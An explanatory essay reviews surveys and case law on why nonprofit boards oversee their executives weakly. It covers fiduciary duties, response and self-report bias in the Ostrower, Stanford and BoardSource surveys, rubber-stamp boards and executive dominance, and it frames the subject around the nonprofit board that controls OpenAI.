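# Why nonprofit boards oversee weakly: the empirical research and what it implies for boards that control AI companies

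## What a nonprofit board is for and what counts as weak oversight

Many American universities, hospitals, museums and food banks are nonprofits. A nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but it may not pay out the surplus as profit, a rule economists call the non-distribution constraint. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, regards this rule as the defining element of the sector, because all nonprofits face it, whereas some have no tax privileges. He also stresses that a nonprofit has no owners. Its donors get no claim on its assets and often no control over it. A board of directors, or trustees, controls the organisation.

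The board hires the executive director, the paid head of staff, and checks that person's work. Researchers have studied this oversight since the 1980s, mostly through surveys, and have found many boards that check less than the law and good-practice guides expect. This oversight now matters for artificial intelligence because the board of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls one of the largest AI companies. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, describes a special class of share that lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its 26% stake. The Foundation is the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report that Slashdot relayed in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

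### Directors, their duties and the executive director

Most nonprofit directors are volunteers whose main work is elsewhere. The *2015 Survey on Board of Directors of Nonprofit Organizations* (Larcker and Meehan, 2015) covered 924 directors in the autumn of 2014. The average board had 15 members, or 21 where the annual budget exceeded $5 million. Asked why they had joined, 86% of directors said they wanted to serve the organisation and 43% said it had asked them (they could give several reasons). The founder still held a seat on 28% of the boards. Ostrower (2014) points out in *Boards as an Accountability Mechanism* that most boards also choose their own successors. Outside membership associations, there is therefore usually no election that could remove a poor director.

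American law places three duties on nonprofit directors. The duty of care requires them to take part in decisions, stay informed and use independent judgement, with the attention that an ordinarily prudent person would give in a similar position. The standard does not require expertise. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interest ahead of their own. A charity may still buy from a director's company if the director discloses the interest and the board makes sure the deal serves the charity. The duty of obedience requires them to follow the organisation's mission and the law.

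In *Nonprofit Governance and Financial Stewardship Workshop*, a presentation from the New York attorney general's office, Sugarman (2026) describes the duty of care as attending meetings, making sure that internal controls protect the money, and helping to choose senior leaders and review their performance. States frame directors' duties differently. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiduciary Duties of a Director* lists only care and loyalty for California, where the mission is protected instead by certain people's right to sue over a breach of charitable trust.

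The same California code allows a board to delegate management so long as the work stays under its "ultimate direction". The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), explaining why organisations have boards, separate decision management, which means proposing a course of action and carrying it out, from decision control, which means approving the proposal and monitoring the results. The executive director and staff handle decision management, and the board handles decision control, backed by its power to hire, dismiss and set the pay of the top manager. In practice the division is less clear, partly because the executive director works in the organisation every day and writes most of what the directors read about it.

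### The outside checks that are missing

Corporate boards can be weak too, but a company has checks besides its board. Its shareholders hold what Fama and Jensen call residual claims, the right to whatever is left once the company has paid everyone else, and they can sell those claims freely. The resulting share price continuously shows the public how investors rate management. If it falls far enough, a rival can buy the shares or win the shareholders' votes and replace both managers and directors. Fama and Jensen think this threat also pushes outside directors to oversee managers properly, because a director who neglects the job until a takeover happens loses standing in the market for directorships.

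A nonprofit has no shares, so it has no share price and nobody can buy it against the board's will. Its results are also harder to judge. Glaeser writes of the "murky missions" of many nonprofits. A company can tie a manager's pay to its stock price, while most nonprofits have no comparable benchmark, and the law forbids them many forms of incentive pay. Agency theory holds that managers need watching because their interests may differ from those of the people they serve, which assumes that those people can be identified. In a company they are the shareholders, but for a nonprofit, Ostrower notes, they could be donors, clients, members or the public, and these groups may want different things.

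According to an old argument, usually cited to Henry Hansmann's 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, the nonprofit form makes up for some of this. A donor who pays for famine relief abroad cannot see whether the food arrives, and has more reason to trust an organisation whose managers cannot keep unspent money for themselves. The ban on distributing profit weakens one motive for cheating, but it gives nobody a motive to find out whether the work is any good, and the board has trouble seeing results just as the donor does.

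Because no takeover can rescue a badly run nonprofit, Fama and Jensen expected its board to provide the oversight. They reasoned that the board cannot safely consist of insiders and experts the insiders picked. It should have few or no voting employees, and its members should be substantial donors who serve unpaid, because people who keep giving their own money or time show other donors that they take control seriously. This theory tries to explain why such boards survive, but it doesn't show that they monitor, since a member can make a large gift without reading the board papers.

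Glaeser is less hopeful about boards and more hopeful about competition. In his model, a manager, who represents both the chief executive and the board, chooses how much to produce and what kind of product, such as how much a hospital emphasises research. Customers pay less and donors give less as the product moves away from what they want, while employees lobby for what they prefer. As the endowment grows, the nonprofit depends less on customers and donors, so competition becomes a weaker check and control shifts towards senior staff. Glaeser interprets the history of American universities, hospitals and art museums this way. He also finds it surprising that nonprofits work so well given their weak governance, and notes that looting of endowments is almost unheard of.

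Takeovers of a sort do occur among nonprofits. Hospitals acquire one another, and the Cato Institute's *Control Without Ownership* observes that these deals change who manages the hospital even though no ownership changes hands. Hwang and Lund (2025) also argue that a shared purpose can substitute for shareholder control, because people who believe in the organisation's aim need less monitoring.

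### Who can hold directors to account

Nonprofits have no shareholders, so enforcement falls mainly to government. State attorneys general investigate charities and take them to court. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, can withdraw a charity's tax exemption or fine individuals who take excessive benefits from it. Ostrower writes that shortages of staff and money have limited both state and federal use of these powers, and that private parties generally lack standing, the legal right to bring such a case. *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* attributes the failure of nonprofit oversight to strict standing rules combined with the cost of monitoring managers. It proposes that charities or their founders hire independent monitors with a contractual right to sue.

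In California, for example, only certain parties may sue over a breach of charitable trust: the attorney general or anyone that office authorizes to sue, the corporation or a member suing on its behalf, an officer, a director, and anyone with a property or contractual interest in the assets. A charity may have no members, and the statute does not list the families it serves or donors who gave without conditions.

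That leaves fellow directors as the most likely private enforcers. *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), a California Supreme Court opinion, concerns whether a director who sues the others can continue the case after she loses her seat on the board. Debra Turner was a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, named after her late partner. She alone opposed a settlement with his disinherited son, which eventually cost $15 million including taxes. In May 2017 she sued the other four directors for breach of their duties. That November the four nominated one another for re-election, and nobody nominated her. Two lower courts held that she had lost the right to continue, comparing her to a shareholder who sells their shares partway through a lawsuit.

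The California Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. The statute lets a director "bring an action", and Turner was a director when she brought hers. The court also reasoned that under the opposite rule, accused directors could end any case by removing the director who filed it. It relied on the attorney general's own admission that he cannot "work alone". California had more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion in assets, and state officials cannot know what a director knows. The court took Turner's allegations as true only to decide whether she could proceed, and did not find that anyone had done wrong. Getting that ruling took her more than six years.

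### Oversight in three steps

Oversight means getting reliable information about what management does, judging whether it serves the mission, and acting on that judgement. Suppose a charity tutors 300 schoolchildren in reading, and after two years they read no better than classmates who had no tutoring. The board could fail to find this out, fail to recognize that the program falls short of the mission, or fail to act.

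A board may never get the information it needs to judge the nonprofit's work. At an education nonprofit, for example, the quarterly papers might include the number of pupils, the hours of teaching and some grateful letters from parents, while the staff don't pass on the test scores. A conscientious director could read every page and still not know whether the pupils are learning.

Directors may also misjudge a reading programme's test scores. If the average rises four points, they may see progress without asking how much classmates outside the programme improved. Some boards use the wrong measure and are satisfied because the programme came in under budget. Glaeser thinks board control is strongest over things that are easy to see, such as salaries and buildings, and a reading programme's effect is not easy to see.

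The directors may instead understand that the tutoring does not work, but leave it alone and ask for another report next year because the executive director designed it, a large grant depends on it, and the chair would rather not have the conversation.

These boards look the same from outside because the programme continues in each case, but they need different remedies. Better reports will not help directors who already know about a problem but will not act.

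Court records show both kinds of failure. Sugarman describes the pension plan of St. Clare's Hospital in Schenectady, New York, whose collapse cost more than 1,100 employees some or all of the benefits they had earned. Between 1998 and 2006 the hospital paid $3.2 million of the $15.2 million in recommended contributions. In four of those years it paid nothing although a payment was due. The board's chairman, Bishop Howard Hubbard, testified that he was sure he had received the financial statements, but he had not noticed the missing contributions. He said he first learned of the fall in the plan's assets on the day he testified. Another director agreed that he had no training in finance or expertise in pensions.

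The case against the National Rifle Association, the American gun-owners' organisation, was more about the board's failure to act. Its leader, Wayne LaPierre, had spent over $600,000 of the association's money on private flights to the Bahamas with family and friends. The court faulted the board and its committees for poor supervision of spending and for failing "to react quickly and decisively once questions about financial management arose". It ordered 13 remedies, including annual compliance reports and changes to the audit committee. Cases like these reach court because the damage was large and somebody investigated, so they show how oversight fails but not how often it does.

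### Telling weak oversight from other failings

Outcomes are a poor measure of a board's oversight. The tutoring charity's directors might have demanded the scores, compared them properly and closed the programme, and the children would still have lost two years. Under New York's statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Duty of directors, officers and key persons*, directors are likewise not liable if they acted in good faith and with proper care, and they may rely on the reports of others unless they know something that makes the reliance unwarranted. An able and honest executive director can also produce good results for years under a board that checks nothing.

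A missing written policy is not the same as weak oversight. Ostrower (2007), in *Nonprofit Governance in the United States*, warned against asking whether boards have policies to avoid wrongdoing without also asking whether the boards serve the mission. Her survey of more than 5,100 nonprofits found that 40% of charities that had done business with their own directors had no written policy on conflicts of interest. Larger charities were more likely to have such a policy and would rank higher on a checklist of documents, but smaller ones were more likely to have had other directors look at the deal. Policies still matter, and New York requires every charity to have one on conflicts. But they are much easier to count than conduct, and the annual federal tax return includes questions about them, so they tend to be overrepresented in what outsiders know about a board.

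Finally, an engaged board can still oversee weakly. Engagement, the time and attention that directors give to the board's work, is necessary for oversight, and Sugarman warns that people who join without enough time cause trouble later. But directors who spend their evenings on a fundraising dinner are also engaged, and they may never have asked for the reading scores. The eleven board roles that Ostrower asked about included fundraising, community relations and educating the public, as well as financial oversight, monitoring programmes and evaluating the chief executive.

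## What the large surveys find about board engagement

Few outsiders watch nonprofit boards at work, so most of what researchers know about engagement comes from asking the people who take part. Many of the commonly quoted numbers come from three American surveys. The Urban Institute, a policy research organisation, ran one in 2005, and Stanford's business school ran another in 2014. BoardSource, which supports and trains nonprofit boards, has repeated its own survey since 1994. The results seem to conflict, since BoardSource's respondents regularly place oversight among their boards' strengths, while nearly half of the Urban Institute's respondents did not call their boards very active in overseeing even the finances.

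### Who answered

Ostrower, who led the Urban Institute's study, worked from a database of public charities that filed the federal tax return, which then meant charities with at least $25,000 in yearly receipts. She grouped them by annual spending and sampled at random from each group to include enough large charities, then weighted the answers to correct for the resulting imbalance. She mailed the questionnaire to each charity's executive director, and 5,115 charities (41%) replied. In her breakdown, 68% of charities spent less than $500,000 a year and only 2% were in the top band, which covered all charities spending more than $40 million. We can therefore learn little from her figures about a nonprofit as large as the OpenAI Foundation.

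Larcker and Meehan at Stanford surveyed 924 directors instead of executives. The directors' organisations were larger than Ostrower's typical charity, with a median annual budget of $1.4 million. A quarter had budgets above $5 million, and about a third had less than $500,000.

BoardSource surveys executives and board chairs and publishes the results as *Leading with Intent*. More than 800 organisations took part in the summer of 2014 for the 2015 edition (BoardSource, *Leading with Intent*, 2015), with nearly 1,100 individual respondents (BoardSource, *Our Work in 2015*, 2016). For the next edition, BoardSource invited 22,708 executives and chairs from its own network and shared an open link through partners and social media. It received replies from 1,378 executives and 381 chairs (BoardSource, *Leading with Intent*, 2017).

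Recent rounds have been smaller. BoardSource's *Overview of LWI Participants* lists 410 executives and 133 chairs, each from a different charity, in its 2023 version, and 468 charities in its 2026 version. Both rounds used convenience samples of people whom BoardSource could reach and who chose to take part. In its account of the 2026 method, BoardSource cautions that the findings may not hold for all American public charities.

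### Money, programmes and the board itself

Ostrower asked executives to rate how active their boards were in each of eleven roles, from "not at all active" to "very active". Slight majorities called their boards very active in financial oversight (52%) and in setting policy (52%). Among charities with a paid professional in charge, 54% said the same about evaluating the executive director. The share was 44% for planning and 32% for monitoring programmes and services. Only 17% of boards were rated very active in monitoring their own performance, and 45% were rated not at all active or not very active.

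She also asked a more factual question, whether the board evaluates at least every two years if the organisation is accomplishing its mission. At 26% of charities, the board did not. The tutoring charity described earlier could be one of them even if no director had broken a rule or missed a meeting.

The Stanford survey found a similar gap between financial oversight and evaluation of the organisation's work. More than half of boards (55%) reviewed financial statements every quarter, most of the 29% that chose "other" looked at monthly bank statements, and 8% reviewed the accounts only once a year. Most boards (92%) also reviewed some performance data, but 46% of directors gave a score of three or lower out of five for their confidence that the data fully and accurately measured success in achieving the mission. More than half (57%) said their organisation did not compare its performance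 with that of similar organisations.

Many boards also lacked formal means of oversight. Some 42% had no audit committee, the group of directors that usually deals with the outside auditor, and 36% never evaluated their own performance. Four in five said they formally evaluated the executive director, but 39% set no explicit targets for the evaluation.

The share of organisations without an audit committee depends heavily on size. It was 72% among those with budgets under $500,000 and 12% among those with more than $5 million. A charity with a budget of $150,000, the median in the smallest group, may have little for such a committee to do, so the lack of one is stronger evidence of weak oversight at a large organisation, such as a hospital, than at a small one.

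Larcker and Meehan asked directors to rate the whole board's engagement, based on the time members gave and how reliably they met their obligations. Directors rated 12% of boards "extremely engaged", 39% "very", 37% "moderately", 10% "slightly" and 1% "not at all". Ratings were higher for the board's understanding of the mission and strategy, which 73% of directors called extremely or very good, and lower for its understanding of directors' own obligations, at 47%.

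Surveys rarely report board time in hours, but BoardSource's 2015 edition found that board chairs gave their organisations an average of 14.5 hours a month. The chair is usually the busiest director, so this average doesn't represent the rest of the board. Only one in five chief executives in the same edition strongly agreed that they had the right people on the board.

### Which boards are more active

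Ostrower then tested which characteristics were associated with a more active board after controlling for others, such as the charity's size. Boards of larger charities were generally more active in internal work such as financial oversight and planning, and less active in fundraising and community relations.

Boards with a paid professional as executive director did more to oversee finances and evaluate the director, but less to monitor programmes. Ostrower interprets this as the professional taking over direct responsibility for the work while the board shifts to overseeing the professional. This division is sensible and resembles Fama and Jensen's split between managing and controlling, but it means the board learns about the programmes mainly from the person it is meant to check. Financial oversight was weaker where the executive director was also a voting member of the board.

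Charities that had trouble finding directors had less active boards in every role Ostrower measured. Recruitment was difficult for 70% of charities and very difficult for 20%. Boards that looked for directors willing to give their time were more active in every role except influencing public policy. Charities whose members elect at least one director also had more active boards in several roles, including financial oversight and programme monitoring. That fits the concern that directors who choose their own successors answer to nobody who could replace them.

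Meeting frequency and board size, two common yardsticks, were poor guides to how active a board was. Boards that met more often were more active in only two of the eleven roles. Large boards were no less active than small ones, although the IRS had suspected that they paid less attention to oversight.

These findings are all correlations, and in some the causation could run either way. A board that has trouble recruiting may end up with reluctant members, but capable people may also refuse to join a board they know is inactive. The executive's mood could also produce the correlation, because the same person answered both questions, and an executive frustrated with the board may describe it as both inactive and hard to fill.

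### Why oversight looks strong in one survey and weak in another

BoardSource asks executives and chairs to give their boards letter grades. In the 2015 edition, the average was 2.65, a B minus. Mission received an A minus, financial oversight and legal and ethical oversight each received a B plus, and fundraising received the lowest grade, a C. Later rounds produced the same general order. Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* reports that boards in the 2023 data rated themselves strongest in oversight and mission and poorly in fundraising.

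Ostrower's activity scores seem to contradict this, but she also had executives rate how well their board performed each role, from "poor" to "excellent". Only 18% rated their board's financial oversight fair or poor. An executive can think the board oversees the finances well without thinking it very active, for instance when a competent treasurer studies the accounts and the other members listen to a ten-minute summary. BoardSource's grades also measure quality, and they put the roles in much the same order as Ostrower's quality ratings.

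| Role | Very active (Ostrower) | Fair or poor (Ostrower) | Executives' grade (BoardSource, 2015) | Chairs' grade (BoardSource, 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial oversight | 52% | 18% | B+ | B+ |
| Evaluating the executive director | 54% | 26% | B− | B |
| Monitoring programmes or performance | 32% | 29% | B− | B |
| Planning or strategy | 44% | 30% | B− | B |
| Community relations | 27% | 36% | C+ | C+ |
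| Fundraising | 29% | 51% | C | C |

The roles do not match exactly. BoardSource's "monitors performance", for example, may cover more than Ostrower's "monitoring programs and services". The results still agree closely, given that the surveys were nine years apart and their respondents were selected so differently.

Part of the conflict also arises because "oversight" covers different things. BoardSource gives boards high grades for financial and legal oversight but a lower one for monitoring performance, which is closer to asking whether the work serves the mission. Ostrower's activity score for monitoring programmes is also lower. Nonprofit Law Blog's summary of the 2023 data also reports that boards do not spend enough time learning about their organisations' programmes. A board can therefore deserve its B plus for financial oversight and still fail at the first step of oversight, which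 is getting reliable information about what the organisation achieves.

BoardSource's sample also tends to make financial oversight look better, because it has a higher proportion of larger charities, whose boards tend to be more active in that area. In its 2026 round, 29% of charities had an annual income below $500,000, while 68% of the charities in Ostrower's breakdown spent less than that.

These findings don't show whether boards have improved since 1994. BoardSource warned in 2017 that its respondents and sample sizes had varied over the years, and it made no statistical comparison between editions. For example, the share of chief executives who found it difficult to recruit directors rose from 44% in 2012 to 58% in the 2015 edition. Recruiting is very unlikely to have become that much harder in two or three years without a visible cause, and a change in who answered could produce the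 same jump.

The published results have also become harder to compare. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's summary, the 2021 edition of BoardSource's report stressed that boards were disconnected from the people they serve and urged boards and executives to reconsider how they spend their time. Since 2023, BoardSource has replaced the single report with short briefs and a data book of all the answers, as described in *Introducing a Series of Focused Briefs*.

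The 2026 survey closed in August. According to BoardSource's *What is Leading with Intent?*, the survey's first brief covers board size, terms, committees, meetings and recruitment, and the other findings will follow. BoardSource's profile of the 2026 participants says that boards "consistently rate themselves strong in mission and fiduciary oversight", but the same sentence appears in its 2023 profile, so it should not count as a new result.

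### Were the Stanford results read too darkly?

Stanford's survey drew grim headlines, including Associations Now's *Nonprofit Boards Largely Ineffective, Stanford Study Finds* (2015). The first finding listed in the Stanford Graduate School of Business announcement (2015) was that 27% of directors did not think their colleagues had a strong understanding of the mission and strategy.

In *A deeper look at a new survey of nonprofit boards* (In Trust, 2015), Rebekah Burch Basinger, who writes about boards and fundraising, objected that favourable answers outweighed unfavourable ones on the key questions. She cited the 73% of directors who rated their board's understanding of the mission extremely or very good, the 90% who reported agreement about mission and strategy, the 92% who gave money, and the 55% whose boards had an audit committee. She concluded that, if the respondents were representative,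 good governance was already helping nonprofits.

Several figures reported from the survey of nonprofit directors group middle answers with negative ones. Larcker and Meehan reported that 48% of directors did not believe their colleagues were very engaged, but 37% chose "moderately engaged" and 11% chose one of the two lowest answers. Associations Now wrote that about half of directors "don't think their colleagues are engaged", which the answers do not support. The Stanford summary described nearly a third of directors as dissatisfied with the board's ability to evaluate performance, but 20% were dissatisfied and 12% were neutral. The 46% with "little to no confidence" in their data include everyone who chose the middle of the scale, and the average answer was 3.5 out of 5.

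The figure for experience is weaker still. Stanford reported that 65% of directors did not consider their board very experienced, but the question defined experience by the number of other boards that members had served on. By that definition, someone with seats on six boards and little time for any of them would count as more experienced than someone who had spent fifteen years on one board and knew its work thoroughly.

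Basinger's reading is too optimistic in other places. She wrote that more than two-thirds of boards regularly assess themselves, which cannot be right if 36% never do. Several of her favourable figures also have little to do with oversight. Directors who give money and agree about the mission may be committed and share the same aims, but still never ask whether the programme works. The strongest evidence for the more pessimistic view comes from factual questions, such as whether the board has ever evaluated itself or compares its results with anyone else's, because the answers do not depend on where a respondent draws the line between "moderately" and "very".

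Ostrower found that 32% of boards were very active in monitoring programmes, about 44% were somewhat active, and 24% fell into the two lowest categories. Most of the boards that were not very active therefore still did some monitoring. That level of activity might be enough for a garden club but would be worrying at a hospital.

### The charities that did not reply

With 5,115 replies, a result of 52% has a margin of sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points, or somewhat more after weighting. Nonresponse by the other 59% of charities could cause a much larger error.

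Suppose that 100 charities received the questionnaire and 41 answered. Executives at about 21 of these (52%) said their boards were very active in financial oversight. If none of the 59 charities that didn't answer had such a board, the true figure is 21 in 100. If all of them did, it is 80 in 100. In general, if a share *r* of those approached respond and a share *s* of the respondents give a certain answer, the true share lies between *rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*). This range is 1 − *r* wide, so only a higher response rate can narrow it, however many questionnaires are sent.

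The same calculation, which ignores Ostrower's weights, gives a range of 13% to 72% for the share of boards that are very active in monitoring programmes, and 7% to 66% for the share that are very active in monitoring themselves. For the share that do not check at least every two years whether the organisation is accomplishing its mission, it gives 11% to 70%.

The extremes of this range are implausible, since the lowest figure would require the 5,115 charities that answered to have all the very active boards. A mild assumption about the charities that didn't answer narrows the range considerably. If their boards were 10 points less likely to be very active in financial oversight, the overall figure would be 46%. If they were half as likely, it would be 37%. For a majority of all boards to be very active, at least 49% of the boards at charities that didn't answer would have to be, so Ostrower's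 finding of a slight majority could easily be wrong for boards as a whole.

Her weights adjust for patterns of non-response, so they can compensate if, say, small charities replied less often than large ones, but not for differences between charities of the same kind. An executive whose board is in disarray may not want to fill in a form about it, while another may welcome the chance to complain. The replies can't be used to tell which was more common.

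BoardSource's surveys are far more exposed to nonresponse bias. Even if all 1,759 replies to the 2017 edition had come from the 22,708 people it invited, the response rate would have been under 8%, and the true figure for any answer among those invited could lie anywhere in a range at least 92 points wide. The 2026 survey was open to any nonprofit executive or chair, so it has no response rate and no such range can be calculated. Most people who replied in 2017 had either joined a network devoted to better boards or followed a link from an organisation that promotes better boards. They probably care more about governance than most, which would tend to raise the grades, though some may have joined because their boards were in trouble.

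### When executives grade their own supervisors

Even if everyone responded, a survey would record only what executives and directors believe about their own organisations, or are willing to report. Ostrower warned that respondents may choose favourable answers despite her promise of confidentiality, so her percentages may be too high. She did not expect this to affect the relationships between boards' characteristics and their activity, because she saw no reason why some kinds of charity would give more favourable answers than others.

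A professional executive who has read the guides to good governance knows which survey answers look respectable, but a volunteer running a small charity may not. Professionals may therefore exaggerate their boards' financial oversight more than volunteers do. If so, part of the link between paid executives and active boards would come from how executives answer the survey.

Executives are also grading a board that can dismiss them. People usually flatter their own organisation when they report on it, and an executive has reason to do so because a poor board reflects badly on the charity. But an executive may also be content with a board that leaves him alone. He notices a lack of donors as soon as the budget falls short, but nobody complains to him that the directors asked too few questions. This could explain why fundraising comes last in survey after survey while oversight looks healthy.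 If so, the good grades for oversight are the least trustworthy.

The chairs' answers are a partial check on the executives' answers, because chairs do not depend on the board for their jobs. In BoardSource's 2015 edition, chairs graded fundraising even lower than executives did, at 1.87 against 1.95, so the low grade does not simply reflect executives wanting more money. However, chairs gave a B for evaluating the executive director and monitoring performance, where executives gave a B minus, and they gave no responsibility a lower letter grade than executives did. Self-report bias would predict a gap in this direction, because chairs lead the work they are grading. The gap is modest, though, and many of the chairs and executives came from different organisations.

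Company surveys raise the same problem. PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, found that 41% of corporate executives rated their boards excellent or good, with confidence concentrated among those closest to the board. PwC suggests that these executives may have a more nuanced view of the board's challenges, but they may equally have more reason to be polite.

Respondents can also give wrong answers unknowingly. Ostrower asked charities whether they had bought goods or services from their own directors, and 75% of those that said no did not require directors to disclose such interests. She points out that some of these charities may have had such dealings without knowing it. A weak board can therefore report no problems because it never set up a way to find them, while a board that checks more carefully may have more to report.

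In the Stanford survey, 87% of directors were satisfied with their executive director's performance, but 32% were not satisfied with the board's ability to evaluate the organisation's performance. If the same directors answered both questions, at least 19% were satisfied with the executive director but not with the board's ability to judge how well the organisation was doing.

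## Rubber-stamp boards and domination by the executive director

Directors who like their executive director but doubt that they can judge the organisation's results probably learned most of what they know about those results from the executive director. Critics of such boards tend to make two complaints at once. One is that the board is a rubber stamp, meaning that it approves management's proposals without scrutiny that could have changed the decision. The other is executive dominance, meaning that the executive director controls the board's information, agenda or membership. A board can have either problem without the other.

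### One without the other

*Improving board performance*, a guide for practitioners in The Philanthropist, describes rubber-stamp meetings as little more than reports "for information" and "routine" motions. Directors tend to complain about such meetings, while executives more often complain about boards that meddle. Some executives regard a passive board as well meaning but unable to understand complicated issues.

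A board can become a rubber stamp without a domineering executive. Large institutions often recruit busy civic leaders who have little time to learn the field, and who cannot argue with much confidence about closing a university faculty or converting half of a hospital's beds from active to chronic care. Their executive director may want a real debate and fail to get one. Sometimes directors follow the chair instead, and The Philanthropist's guide warns about charismatic chairs whose colleagues adopt their vision without thinking much for themselves. *The power‐structure model of non‐profit governance*, which draws on qualitative data, suggests that a chair with better information may end up in a power struggle with directors who have more expertise.

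An executive director can dominate a board that is not a rubber stamp, and this is harder to spot. Suppose the directors of the tutoring charity go through the budget line by line and reject two or three of the executive director's proposals each year. They are not a rubber stamp, because their scrutiny changes decisions. But if she chooses which figures they see, and those figures have never included the reading scores, she still controls whether they discuss the most important subject.

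Murray, Bradshaw and Wolpin (1992), in *Power in and around nonprofit boards*, began with in-depth case studies and found that the distribution of power best explained the differences they saw. They identified five patterns of governance: boards dominated by the chief executive, boards dominated by the chair, boards whose members share power, boards split into competing factions, and boards on which nobody has much power. They then surveyed voluntary-sector boards and looked for links between these patterns and directors' backgrounds, the organisation's circumstances, and the effectiveness of both the board and the organisation. Only one of the five patterns is executive dominance, so a passive board by itself is weak evidence of it.

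### Reading a unanimous vote

A unanimous vote can follow either careful review or almost none. Suppose a charity's twelve directors vote unanimously in June to take its reading programme into a second district, and the minutes record only that the motion carried. On one such board, the programme committee saw a draft in February that covered six new schools. It asked for the scores of children who had no tutoring, sent the draft back twice, and cut it to two schools with a test after the first year, so by June the directors had nothing left to dispute. On another board, the directors received a forty-page paper the evening before the meeting and voted after four minutes.

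A unanimous vote hardly helps an outsider tell these boards apart. If careful boards vote unanimously 90% of the time and rubber-stamp boards 99% of the time, one unanimous vote raises the odds that a board is a rubber stamp by a factor of only 1.1. Forty in a row would raise them by a factor of about 45, but only if careful directors express their disagreements in open votes, since a board that settles them in committee could also vote unanimously every time.

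Earlier drafts are better evidence. If the version the board approved differs in substance from management's first version because a director objected, at least one director examined the proposal. Postponed and withdrawn proposals are also useful evidence. However, an executive director who expects hard questions may drop a weak idea before anyone else sees it, so the directors' influence leaves no trace in the drafts. Another may pad the budget so that the directors have something to cut.

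Counting the questions a board asks can mislead too. *Opening the 'black box'* (Watson, Husband and Ireland, 2020) reviews studies whose researchers watched boards meet. In one of them, Young (2016) studied the governing boards of four London schools. The governors asked plenty of questions, using guidance from Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, but Young thought they were passive about the underlying issue of what a good education was. The number of questions matters less than whether a different answer would have changed the decision, and whether the board member asking had information that management had not supplied.

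Staff often write the minutes, and many boards record only decisions, so thin minutes are weak evidence of a rubber-stamp board. Committee minutes, the dates on which papers went out and written questions between meetings are usually more informative. People's memories are less reliable than these records. In the 1970s Schwartzman (1989) watched the board of an American community mental health centre choose a new director from an internal and an external candidate. Participants later described the choice of the internal candidate as a foregone conclusion, but her field notes show that it had not looked like one during the meeting and that some board members had not supported him or her. If she had relied on later interviews, she could have mistaken an open decision for a formality.

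Any kind of board will approve good proposals, so a board's record with bad ones is the most informative. An investigator could find decisions that went wrong for reasons someone could have known at the time, then check whether any director asked about those reasons.

### How an executive director comes to dominate

American law puts the board above the executive director, so dominance has to develop in practice. It can do so without any bad intent.

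The executive director's domination of the board begins with information, because the directors may meet only six times a year and learn about the work from formal, second-hand reports. The executive decides how to describe a problem to them. According to The Philanthropist's guide, if clients complain in the local newspaper, an executive can tell the board either that the charity is short of money or that its programmes do not meet clients' needs. The directors will discuss fundraising in the first case and the programmes in the second. The executive also has a large say in which solutions they think feasible.

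The chair often decides the board's agenda, but a chair with a full-time job elsewhere may accept the executive director's draft. Parker (2007), in *Internal governance in the nonprofit boardroom*, found that changes to the structure of the agenda directly affected how much two association boards concentrated on strategy and policy. If an executive director fills the first ninety minutes with staff presentations, the board has little time left for difficult questions, whether she meant to avoid them or only wanted the directors to meet the staff.

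The executive director's expertise makes these advantages harder to challenge. A board member who runs a shipping firm can read the tutoring charity's accounts, but he has no easy way to check the executive director's claim that reading scores always dip in the first year.

The executive director may also influence who joins the board. Most boards choose their own successors, and she is a natural source of names because she knows the organisation's supporters best. She may also have a say in who chairs the board and its committees. Even if she isn't trying to pick allies, she is likely to suggest people she gets on with. Ostrower found that boards that valued friendship or acquaintance with existing directors when recruiting were less active in every role except fundraising. That finding concerns friends of the directors, not of the executive director, but a director may find it just as hard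 to press an executive director who brought him onto the board.

Finally, the executive director can outlast the directors. If directors may serve at most two three-year terms, then by her seventh year everyone who hired her has left the board, and every remaining director has learned how the board behaves during her time. Brown and Guo asked the chief executives of community foundations, which pool and distribute local donations, which board roles mattered most to them. According to the summary in Renz (2011), *Adding a Few More Pieces to the Puzzle*, boards paid less attention to oversight where the chief executive had served for a long time. Long-serving executives may have gained power over their boards, or directors may check less because the executive has earned their trust over many years. O'Regan and Oster (2005), who studied New York nonprofits in *Does the Structure and Composition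 of the Board Matter?*, suspected that powerful executives also steer boards towards fundraising.

Many people inside nonprofits seem to accept that the executive director is really in charge. Heimovics and Herman (1990), in *Responsibility for Critical Events in Nonprofit Organizations*, asked chief executives, board presidents and senior staff about important events that had gone well or badly. All three groups, including the executives themselves, saw the chief executive as centrally responsible for both successes and failures. This nearly reverses the legal position, in which the board is ultimately responsible. But the study measured whom people credit and blame, and they may hold an executive responsible for a failed merger because she ran it, even if the directors scrutinised every stage.

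Directors may be the last to notice that the executive director dominates their board. *Leadership on the Board*, a chapter on board self-assessment from Milne Publishing, lists statements that may indicate trouble if many directors agree with them. One is that the chief executive's information is "sometimes inadequate or too slanted". Directors whose only source is the executive director cannot tell whether that is true, so their disagreement with the statement is weak evidence that the information is good.

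### What observers saw in the boardroom

The studies that Watson and colleagues reviewed avoid some of the problems of surveys because the researcher does not have to rely on an executive's opinion of the board. Most are about nonprofits or public bodies in Britain and Australia. Overall, the reviewers found that boards spend most of their meeting time receiving information and offering mild challenge.

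Peck (1995) used a structured sheet to record behaviour at 15 board meetings over 18 months at a trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), a public body that runs health services. The board spent most of its time hearing information and approving proposals, and about 5% challenging managers, though he thought the challenges had more effect than their length suggested. He called the board "primarily passive". His figures exclude the confidential part of the meetings, where directors might have been blunter, and he was a manager employed by the trust, on secondment to a university.

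Parker served on the boards of two large Australian professional associations for a year, then studied them for two more as a full member, attending about 80% of board and committee meetings. According to Watson and colleagues, he found that directors tended either to accept the recommendations of board committees passively or to question them mildly. Because the recommendations came from the board's own committees, some directors may already have examined them, as with the twelve directors who voted in June, so the boards were not necessarily rubber-stamping them. Parker also found that both boards actively managed the recruitment, terms and rotation of their members, which removes one of the usual ways an executive comes to dominate a board. The relationship between board and chief executive also varied.

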